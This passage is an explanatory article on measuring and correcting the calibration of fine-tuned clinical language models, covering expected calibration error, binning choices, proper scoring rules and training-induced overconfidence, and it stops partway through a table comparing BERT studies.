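# Calibrating Fine-Tuned Clinical Language Models Before Deployment

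## What does it mean for a clinical language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A clinical language model is one trained or adapted on medical text, such as discharge summaries and radiology reports. Fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples of one task, turns the model into a classifier that outputs a label and a probability for each new note. The classifier is calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the labels it gives with probability 0.8 should be correct.

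Researchers have fine-tuned these models to predict outcomes, such as whether a patient will die within 30 days or stay in intensive care for more than a day. The models are also used for medical coding. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which a model scores every diagnosis and procedure code in a fixed list, sometimes thousands long, and keeps the codes that score above a cut-off. Hospitals can also use a classifier for triage, where software settles the clear cases and a clinician reviews the unclear ones. This kind of triage depends on accurate probabilities. Yet *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of work on risk prediction with clinical language models has judged how well the models separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients and given calibration little attention.

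### From a discharge note to a probability

NYUTron, a model that NYU Langone Health in New York ran on live discharges, was trained in two steps. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, first trained a 109-million-parameter network to fill in masked words in 7.25 million hospital notes. They then fine-tuned it to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

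When a physician signs a discharge note, the records system sends the text to a server, where software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the first 512. An encoder, a network that processes all these tokens at once, then turns each one into a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides of it. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) note in *BioClinical ModernBERT* that developers have traditionally preferred encoders for classification over decoders, networks that generate text one token at a time.

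Text beyond the 512-token limit never reaches the model. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) address this by cutting each note into overlapping chunks, encoding the chunks separately and pooling the results. Sounack and colleagues' encoder accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for most notes in one pass.

A final linear layer takes weighted sums of the encoder's output and produces a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

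$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a note gets a logit of 2.0 for "no return" and 0.0 for "return". Then $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{0}$ is 1, so the probabilities are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. The predicted label is the class with the higher probability, here "no return", and the model's confidence is the probability of that class, 0.88. The predicted risk is the probability of the adverse outcome, here "return", which is 0.12.

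A hospital can act on a predicted risk below one half. Jiang and colleagues flagged every patient with a predicted risk of 0.07 or more, a cut-off they chose to catch over 80% of returning patients in their validation data. The patient in the example, whose risk is 0.12, would be flagged even though the model's confidence in "no return" is 0.88. After each prediction, the server stored the result and generated an email to the physician who had signed the note.

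### Scoring labels and rankings

Between January and April 2022 the model processed 29,286 discharges, and 3,271 of those patients came back within 30 days. The recall and precision that Jiang and colleagues published fix the rest of the confusion table, up to rounding:

| | Came back | Did not come back |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 2,692 | about 10,389 |
| **Not flagged** | 579 | about 15,626 |

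Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model put on the correct side of the cut-off, here about 63%. A rule that flagged nobody would score 89%, because most patients do not come back. Precision is the share of flagged patients who did come back, about 21%, and recall is the share of returning patients whom the model flagged, 82%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

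For this table it comes to 0.33.

All four numbers depend on the cut-off, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who was not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. NYUTron reached 0.787 in the live trial. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it.

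These measures use only the order of the probabilities or which side of a cut-off they fall on. A model can score well on all of them and still assign a probability of 0.99 to answers that are correct only 90% of the time.

### The definition

The usual formal statement comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

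$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. A model that gets only 65 right is overconfident at that level, and one that gets 95 right is underconfident.

Calibration is older than machine learning and comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen of them put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of those occasions (53%), so the forecasts in that range were slightly too low. A single forecast could not have shown this. Similarly, one patient who comes back after a prediction of 12% is no evidence against the model, because about 12 in every 100 such patients should come back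 if the model is calibrated.

Evaluators cannot check exactly whether a model meets this definition, because confidence varies continuously and a finite test set may contain only one answer with a confidence of 0.8137. They therefore group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a weighted average of the gaps between the two.

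For a task with two classes there is another thing to calibrate, the predicted risk. Here the condition is that among patients with predicted risk $s$, a fraction $s$ have the outcome:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{risk} = s) = s$$

Calibrated risk is a stricter requirement than calibrated confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk of 0.8 and another 100 a risk of 0.2. It predicts "event" for the first group and "no event" for the second, with a confidence of 0.8 in both cases. If 70 patients in the first group and 10 in the second have the event, the model is right about 70 patients in the first group and 90 in the second, or 160 out of 200. Its confidence of 0.8 is therefore perfectly calibrated, but both risks are too high by ten percentage points. The errors cancel because the confidence calculation pools both predicted labels. Silva Filho and colleagues treat the various definitions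 of calibration as equivalent when there are only two classes, but this example is an exception. If the risks are right at both 0.8 and 0.2, however, the confidence at 0.8 must be right too.

A clinician deciding about a particular outcome usually needs to know its risk. Most machine-learning papers on calibration report on the model's confidence instead, so a good published result may not show whether the model's risk estimates are calibrated.

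### Same ranking, different probabilities

Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. Take 300 discharged patients in three equal groups, and two models that sort them identically:

| Group | Patients | Came back | Risk from calibrated model | Risk from overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| High | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

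Both models rank the groups in the same order (high, middle, low), so both have an AUROC of 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, they also assign the same labels, so each has an accuracy of 73% and an F1 of 0.60. Only their probabilities differ. The overconfident model gives 200 answers with confidence 0.90 ("no return" for the middle group, "return" for the high group), and 130 of them (65%) are right.

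*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more drastic example from outside language models. ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91 in the paper's data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then have an estimated probability below any sensible cut-off for advanced surgery.

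A model can also be calibrated without telling patients apart. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, notes that a model which always predicts the most common class, with that class's frequency as its confidence, has no calibration error. In the NYU trial, a model that gave every patient a risk of 11.17% would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to call after discharge.

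### Why the number itself has to be right

A ward that phones the 20 highest-risk patients each week only needs the model to rank patients well, but calibration matters when a decision depends on the probability itself.

Cut-offs are the clearest case. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating a patient who has the condition and $H$ the harm of treating one who does not. At risk $p$, treatment is worthwhile on average when $pB > (1-p)H$, which rearranges to

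$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}.$$

Clinicians who use ADNEX often take 10% as the cut-off for advanced surgery. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that treats a cancer, and valuing the benefit of treating a cancer at nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. The derivation assumes that $p$ is accurate. If only 3% of patients given a 10% risk have cancer, surgeons will operate on patients they would have spared had they known the true risk. Van Calster and colleagues warn that miscalibration at the cut-off can leave patients worse off than treating everyone or treating no one.

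This has happened with real models, though again not language models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study in two million patients. The AUROCs were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the customary cut-off of 20%, QRISK2-2011 picked out 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham picked out 206. NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so using it would have sent nearly twice as many men for treatment, even though it ranked patients marginally better.

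Automatic rules are more vulnerable to miscalibration than clinicians are, since a physician who sees an implausible 0.90 can recheck the chart. Guo and colleagues suggest handing a case to a doctor when a diagnostic network's confidence is low, and Wang and colleagues envisage a similar arrangement for clinical language models. The two models in the table have the same accuracy, F1 and AUROC, but they would produce very different results if a hospital accepted any answer with confidence above 0.85 and referred the rest to physicians. With the calibrated model, only the low group (confidence 0.90) exceeds 0.85, so the software decides 100 cases, gets 10 wrong, and leaves the other 200 to physicians. With the overconfident model, all 300 cases exceed 0.85, so the software decides every case without physician review and gets 80 wrong.

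### Three sets of labelled notes

Measuring and correcting calibration requires labelled notes that the model was not trained on. Developers therefore split their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's weights and the calibration set to fit any correction to the probabilities, such as temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number. They keep the test set for the final measurement.

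The training set cannot also serve as the calibration set, because a large model may classify nearly all its training notes correctly. High confidence would look justified on those notes but would not be on notes from new patients. Many projects already have a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and Guo and colleagues allow that set to be used for calibration too. A separate set is better, since the developers have already picked the version of the model that does best on the validation notes.

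Fitting the correction on the test set can make calibration look better than it would on new patients. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) reports that temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.2129 to 0.0240, but the temperature was fitted on the same patients used to compute both figures. The paper presents this as a proof of concept and adds that real use requires a held-out calibration set. Because only one parameter was fitted, the improvement is probably overstated only slightly, but measuring by how much would require cases not used in the fitting.

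How developers split the data also matters. Mu and Chen had 49,832 notes from 39,705 patients, so some patients had more than one, and they kept all of a patient's notes on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test score would partly reflect training on other notes from the same patients. Jiang and colleagues held out an additional test set from June to December 2021, the months after their training data ended. AUROC was 84.1% on a random test set from the training period and 80.2% on the later notes, which are closer to what a deployed model will process.

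Rare outcomes also make the data harder to split. Only about 1,830 of Mu and Chen's notes belong to patients who died within 30 days of leaving hospital, so a random tenth of the data would contain around 183 of those notes. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve.

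## How is expected calibration error computed, and what does it miss?

To compute ECE, an evaluator runs the model on the test set, records the confidence of each label and whether the label was right, and sorts the notes into bins by confidence. Ten bins of equal width would cover 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on up to 1. Within each bin $B_m$ the evaluator takes the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of labels that were right, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. Guo and colleagues give the formula as

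$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of notes in bin $m$ and $n$ the number of notes overall. Suppose a test set has 1,000 notes, and their confidences fall in three of the ten bins:

| Confidence bin | Notes | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of notes × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
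| 0.9 to 1.0 | 800 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.0400 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 120 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.0120 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 80 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.0112 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.063. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.14. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

The top bin has the smallest gap but does the most harm. A confidence of 0.98 implies 16 errors in 800 notes, but the model makes 56, or 3.5 times as many, and a hospital that accepts high-confidence labels without review would accept all 56. ECE doesn't show this ratio because it uses the difference between confidence and accuracy. It treats a confidence of 0.98 with an accuracy of 0.93 the same as a confidence of 0.58 with an accuracy of 0.53, even though the error rate in the second case is only about an eighth higher than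 the confidence implies.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence (a survey by Wang (2023), *Calibration in Deep Learning*, reverses these). All three points in the example lie below. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's mean confidence rather than its centre. If the top bin's point were drawn at the bin's centre, 0.95, it would appear to be 0.02 from the diagonal instead of 0.05. The diagram also doesn't show how many notes are in each bin unless the evaluator adds a histogram.

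### What moves the number when the model stays the same

Two evaluators can get different ECEs from the same model and the same notes, usually because they bin the notes differently. In the example above, the number of bins happens to make little difference. With all 1,000 notes in a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.945, the accuracy is 0.882 and the gap is again 0.063, because the model is overconfident in all three original bins.

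Overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out, so ECE can miss both. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 500 notes at confidence 0.91 and 500 at 0.99, and the model is right on 95% of each group. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it contributes nothing to the ECE, even though every confidence is off by 0.04. Splitting the bin at 0.95 would make the error show up in the ECE. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that for any fixed set of bins, some distribution of cases gives a model a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that when a new method lowers ECE, it can be hard to tell whether calibration has improved or more errors are canceling out.

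With plenty of data, finer bins can reveal calibration error that coarse bins hide. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins.

With few notes, using more bins inflates ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model labels 200 notes, all with confidence of about 0.9, and the evaluator sorts them into ten bins of 20. On average, 18 labels per bin will be correct, but by chance one bin might have 16 and another 20. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, these chance differences add up instead of cancelling, and the model's expected ECE is about 0.05. It would be 0.07 with 20 bins and 0.04 with five. With 2,000 notes in ten bins, it would fall to about 0.017.

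*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) distinguishes two errors in the binned estimate, sampling noise in each bin's averages and cancellation within the bin. Noise raises the estimate and cancellation lowers it. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the net effect by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, generated artificial test sets whose true calibration error they could calculate, and compared that error with the binned estimate. The estimate could be too high or too low, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. The bias was upward and largest for models at or near perfect calibration. This complicates checking a correction such as temperature scaling, because the better the correction works, the more of the remaining ECE is noise.

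The placement of the bins also affects ECE. Fine-tuned classifiers tend to give most notes a high confidence, so with equal-width bins, one or two bins determine nearly the whole ECE and the others hold only a few notes. Equal-count bins put the same number of notes in each. In the worked example, ten such bins would hold 100 notes each, and eight of them would cover the range above 0.9, enough to show whether predictions at 0.999 are correct more often than those at 0.95. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins reduced bias for every binned estimator they tried, and Nixon and colleagues found that they gave steadier rankings of recalibration methods when the number of bins changed.

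Some of the 0.063 ECE could be due to chance. To estimate how much, an evaluator can assume the model is perfectly calibrated, simulate a right-or-wrong result for each note using the model's stated confidence as the probability of being right, and compute ECE on the simulated results, repeating this many times. For the three bins above, the simulated ECE averages about 0.009, so most of the 0.063 is real miscalibration. The maximum calibration error is much less certain because it comes from the bin with only 80 notes. A 95% interval for that bin's accuracy runs from roughly 0.49 to 0.70, which puts the gap anywhere between 0.04 and 0.25.

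Detecting small miscalibrations requires a large test set. In a simulation with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, Roelofs and colleagues could reliably detect an error of 2 percentage points only with more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 10 points. These figures are only a rough guide to how many labelled notes a hospital needs, because the simulation used a version of ECE that squares the gaps and clinical models' confidences are less evenly spread.

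### Estimators that correct for noise or do without bins

A debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of how much noise has inflated the calibration error. This is simplest for squared gaps. Chance variation adds about $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})/|B_m|$ to a bin's squared gap, so in the 80-note bin the squared gap of 0.0196 includes roughly 0.003 of noise, leaving 0.0166. Ordinary ECE has no such simple formula. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a procedure proposed by Kumar and colleagues, which treats each bin's accuracy as a draw from a normal distribution, redraws it many times to estimate how much noise inflates the gap, and subtracts that amount. The result can be slightly negative for a well-calibrated model.

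Roelofs and colleagues instead let the data determine the number of bins. Their "sweep" estimator starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It stops when accuracy falls at higher confidence, because such a fall is more likely to be noise than a real property of the model.

Other estimators don't use bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, object that ECE can jump when the predictions barely change. If half of all patients have an event and a model gives everyone a risk of 0.5, its calibration error is zero. If the model instead gives 0.501 to the patients who will have the event and 0.499 to the others, its true calibration error is 0.499, because everyone at 0.501 has the event and nobody at 0.499 does. The binned estimate depends on where the bin edges are. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5 and give 0.499, while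 15 put both groups in the same bin and give zero.

Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a weighted average. At each point on the probability scale, it averages the differences between outcome and prediction over all cases, giving the most weight to cases with nearby predictions. It then averages the absolute values of these results across the scale. In the example, smooth ECE would rise from zero to only about 0.02. The method sets the width of the weighting automatically, so the evaluator has nothing to tune, and it produces a matching reliability diagram with a smooth curve. Language-model researchers already use smooth ECE, sometimes with a fixed width. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) sets the width to 0.05 to make its results easier to compare with older binned ones.

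Two estimators from 2026 take other routes. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a correction to the model's probabilities on part of the test data and measure how much it helps on the rest. A poor correction can only recover too little of the error, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true value. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the cases by predicted risk and compare neighbours:

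$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1})$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted risk of the $i$-th case in the sorted list and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the model is calibrated, the products average to zero. If it overstates the risk in some region, neighbours there both tend to have negative differences, and their product is positive. The result estimates the squared calibration error, and on average it too never exceeds the true value. Chatterjee and Barber also explain that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate, however large the sample, without assumptions about how smoothly the true frequency changes with the prediction.

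Recommendations still differ. Roelofs and colleagues favour equal-count bins, with debiasing for models that are probably close to calibrated and the sweep for models that are not. The PyPI page for Błasiok and Nakkiran's Python package recommends smooth ECE and advises against the package's own binned diagrams. In the newest comparison, Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers of tabular data, using artificial labels so they could calculate the true error. Most of the estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. Yet for ordinary ECE in two-class tasks, plain binning with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with their own default method, although a variant of that method did slightly better than both.

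None of these comparisons used clinical notes, but they agree well enough to act on. For a two-class clinical model, ECE with 15 equal-count bins is a sound default, and smooth ECE is a useful check that the result is not an artifact of the binning. Equal-width bins are still worth reporting for comparison with older papers. Developers should state which estimator they used and give a confidence interval, which they can get by resampling the test notes with replacement and recomputing the estimate each time.

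### What a perfect measurement would still leave out

Even an accurate estimate of ECE doesn't reveal when a calibrated model is useless, like the one in section one that gave every NYU patient the base rate of 11.17%. In practice, the base rate would come from the training data, so the ECE would be near zero. If 10.5% of the training cases had been readmissions, the ECE on the test patients would be 0.007, which most developers would consider a good result. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) therefore recommends plotting calibration together with sharpness, a measure of how informative the predictions are. Otherwise, a correction can seem to improve a model when it has only made the predictions less informative.

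Binning by confidence in the predicted label can also hide errors. In section one's example of 200 patients, the errors for the two predicted labels cancelled, so ECE on confidence is zero. Binning by predicted risk, and comparing each bin's average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event, gives 0.10. For a two-class clinical task, this second calculation is the one to report. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* defines ECE this way.

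With three or more classes, the confidence version can pass over a rare diagnosis altogether. Say a model reads 1,000 notes from breathless patients and gives each of them the same probabilities:

| Diagnosis | Probability from the model | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Heart failure | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The model always predicts pneumonia with confidence 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But embolism, which can kill within hours, is eight times as common as the model's probabilities imply.

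Class-wise ECE catches this. The evaluator bins the notes separately by the probability of each class $k$, compares that probability with how often the class occurs, and averages over the $K$ classes:

$$\text{Class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{freq}(B_{m,k}) - \text{conf}(B_{m,k})\bigr|$$

Here $\text{freq}(B_{m,k})$ is the share of notes in the bin that truly belong to class $k$, and $\text{conf}(B_{m,k})$ is the average probability the model gave that class. For the table, the formula gives (0 + 0.07 + 0.07)/3, or about 0.047.

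Averaging over classes creates another problem when there are thousands of them, as in medical coding. Most codes correctly get a probability near zero on most notes, and their tiny calibration errors pull the average down. Nixon and colleagues suggest excluding probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01. This keeps the average from hiding errors on common codes, but it would also exclude any embolism to which the model gave a probability of 0.005. Kumar and colleagues let the evaluator weight each class by its importance, which seems better suited to medicine, where someone can say in advance which diagnoses are dangerous to miss.

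ECE can miss poor calibration on rare outcomes even when the evaluator bins by predicted risk. Suppose a model correctly predicts a risk of 0.02 for 950 patients but predicts 0.60 for another 50, of whom only 30% have the event. The model predicts twice the actual risk for the patients on whom the hospital will act, yet the ECE is only 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 because ECE weights each bin by its share of patients. Evaluators therefore need to check the high-risk bins separately.

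### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the model states the true probability. The two in common use are the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL), and for both of them lower is better. In a two-class task with predicted risk $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$ (1 or 0), the Brier score is the mean squared difference between them:

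$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

NLL is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_i(\text{true label})$$

Some software sums the Brier score over both classes, which doubles it, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

A short calculation shows why the Brier score is proper. Suppose that among patients to whom a model gives risk $p$, a fraction $q$ have the event. Their expected score is

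$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is the squared calibration gap, which is zero only when $p = q$. The second term does not depend on the stated risk. It is smallest when $q$ is near 0 or 1, which happens when the model has sorted patients into groups where nearly all or almost none have the event. Sorting patients this way is discrimination, or something very close to it. Berta and colleagues give the general result that every proper score splits into a calibration error and a remainder of this kind.

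The 300 discharged patients from section one, whom a calibrated and an overconfident model ranked in the same order, make the split concrete. The table adds a model that gives everyone the base rate of one third, and computes ECE on predicted risk with each group in its own bin:

| Model | AUROC | ECE | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.180 | 0.536 |
| Overconfident | 0.75 | 0.193 | 0.225 | 0.719 |
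| Base rate for everyone | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.222 | 0.637 |

AUROC does not distinguish the calibrated model from the overconfident one, and ECE does not distinguish the calibrated model from one that predicts the base rate for every patient without using the notes. The Brier score and NLL both rank the calibrated model first and the overconfident model last, below the base-rate model. The overconfident model ranks patients usefully, but its distorted probabilities outweigh that benefit in both scores.

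NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer given with probability 0.99 adds 4.6 to the NLL sum and one given with 0.999 adds 6.9, while the Brier penalty for a single case is at most 1. This makes NLL sensitive to the errors that matter most in automatic use, but also to mistakes in the labels, so one discharge note with the wrong code in the record can outweigh hundreds of good predictions.

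Neither score can replace ECE, because both mix calibration with discrimination. A lower Brier score may mean that the probabilities are better calibrated, that the model better distinguishes patients with different outcomes, or that a large gain in one outweighed a small loss in the other.

### A study in which the two measures disagreed

*Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, a 2025 study by Abumelha, AL-Ghamdi and colleagues in JMIR Medical Informatics, reports ECE and the Brier score moving in opposite directions. Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, their model is generative. They fine-tuned Mistral Nemo, an open language model, to find features such as a symptom or a piece of family history in notes that medical students had written for a US licensing exam. A second round of training penalised the model for being confident about wrong extractions. Over five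 passes through a training set of 100 notes, ECE worsened from 0.060 to 0.147, while the Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.036.

The model's average confidence explains both. It stayed at 0.84 while F1 rose from 0.819 to 0.986. Confidence and performance nearly matched at the start, but by the end the model was underconfident by 0.146, which is nearly all of the final ECE.

The Brier score improved because the remainder shrank by more than the squared gap grew. If a model always states 0.84 and is right 98.6% of the time, the squared gap is 0.146², or 0.021, and the remainder is 0.986 × 0.014, or 0.014. They add up to 0.035, close to the reported 0.036. For the starting value, the same calculation gives 0.149, but the study reports 0.087, probably because Abumelha and colleagues gave partial credit for extractions that overlapped with the right answer. Partial credit produces fewer extreme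 errors than strict right-or-wrong scoring.

Abumelha and colleagues call the outcome a desirable trade-off for medicine because too little confidence is safer than too much. That is fair if the alternative is a model that assigns high confidence to its wrong answers, but a hospital that reviewed every answer with confidence below 0.9 would have clinicians checking answers that were nearly all correct. ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so it would also be 0.147 for a model whose confidence was too high by the same amount. Berta and colleagues address this by splitting the calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts that add up to the total. All of the 0.063 in the example of 1,000 notes at the start of this section is overconfidence, while nearly all of the final 0.147 in the exam-note study is underconfidence.

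## Why do fine-tuned language models become overconfident?

The exam-note model in the last section ended up underconfident, but most fine-tuned classifiers become overconfident, mainly because of the loss they minimise in training. That loss is the average NLL over the training notes, which developers usually call cross-entropy. It can keep falling long after the model predicts every training label correctly.

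With two classes, the loss on a single note depends only on the gap between the two logits and on which label is true:

| Confidence | Logit gap | Loss if the label is right | Loss if it is wrong | Average loss if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 2.30 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.692 |

Once the model classifies every training note correctly, only the third column affects training. Raising the probability of the true label, $p$, from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts the loss by 99%, and the model can do this without changing any predicted label by multiplying its logits by about three. The loss falls at a rate of $1-p$ as the logit gap widens. That rate drops from 0.1 to 0.001 over the range in the table but never reaches zero.

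On new notes, enlarging the logits also raises confidence where the model is wrong, because the same weights produce the logits for every note. Suppose a new note has a logit gap of 1.0 in favour of the wrong label. The model's confidence in that label is 0.73, and tripling the logits raises it to 0.95. If the model is right on 90% of new notes, its average loss on them more than doubles, while its training loss falls almost to zero.

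A few training errors would limit how large the logits grow. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that if a model misclassifies at least one case in a labelled set, some finite multiple of its logits gives the lowest cross-entropy on that set. If it classifies every case correctly, a larger multiple always gives a lower loss. They state the result for a calibration set, but the algebra is the same for a training set. If all notes had the same logit gap and the model got 99 of 100 training notes right, cross-entropy would be lowest at a confidence of 0.99. So minimizing cross-entropy calibrates the model to its accuracy on the training notes. If that accuracy is 99% and accuracy on new patients is 90%, confidence on new patients will be about nine percentage points too high.

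Minimising cross-entropy can make a model overconfident even though cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, an apparent paradox that Mattei and Loureiro raise. A proper scoring rule guarantees that accurate probabilities give the best expected score on new cases. The average score on the training data stops being a good estimate of that expected score once the model has fitted the particular labels in that data.

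### Falling error, rising loss

Guo and colleagues documented this in 2017 in a 110-layer network trained to sort photographs into 100 classes. They tracked its error rate and NLL on test images. Both dropped at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), when the schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value. After that, the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by test NLL, while its test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

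This affects which saved version of a model a developer should keep. In that run, validation loss reached its lowest point before validation error did, so choosing the most accurate version would have meant keeping a more overconfident network.

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues later examined what had changed. Networks had become much larger, and when the team varied depth and width separately, ECE grew substantially with each. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to make training easier, also worsened calibration in a six-layer network, though accuracy rose slightly.

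Guo and colleagues' result on weight decay fits the cross-entropy mechanism most directly. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which limits how far the logits can grow, and developers had come to use less of it. In networks that differed only in this penalty, calibration kept improving as the penalty increased, well past the level that gave the best accuracy. The researchers say they cannot claim that any of the factors they studied causes miscalibration.

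### Two studies of BERT that disagree

Fine-tuned language models seem to be an extreme case of what Guo and colleagues described. BERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters, has the same kind of masked-word pretraining as NYUTron, and developers then fine-tune all of its parameters on a comparatively small labelled set. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, compared BERT with TextCNN, a much smaller network without this pretraining, on sorting newsgroup posts into 15 topics. BERT was more accurate (87.4% versus 83.9%) but had a higher ECE (9.5% versus 4.0%). If BERT was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 97%, which implies about 3 errors per 100 posts, but it made almost 13.

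Kong and colleagues attribute overconfidence to over-parameterisation, meaning that the model has far more adjustable weights than the labelled data can determine. Their comparison of BERT with TextCNN cannot establish this, because the two models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size.

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, got a much more favourable result. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a model of the same design with more extensive pretraining, and compared them with two smaller networks, DA and ESIM, that had no such pretraining. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP), and which of four sentences best continues a description (SWAG). The table gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percent and averaged over five training runs, on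 test data from the same source as the training data:

| Model | Parameters | SNLI | QQP | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 382,000 | 84.6 / 1.0 | 85.9 / 3.4 | 46.8 / 6.0 |
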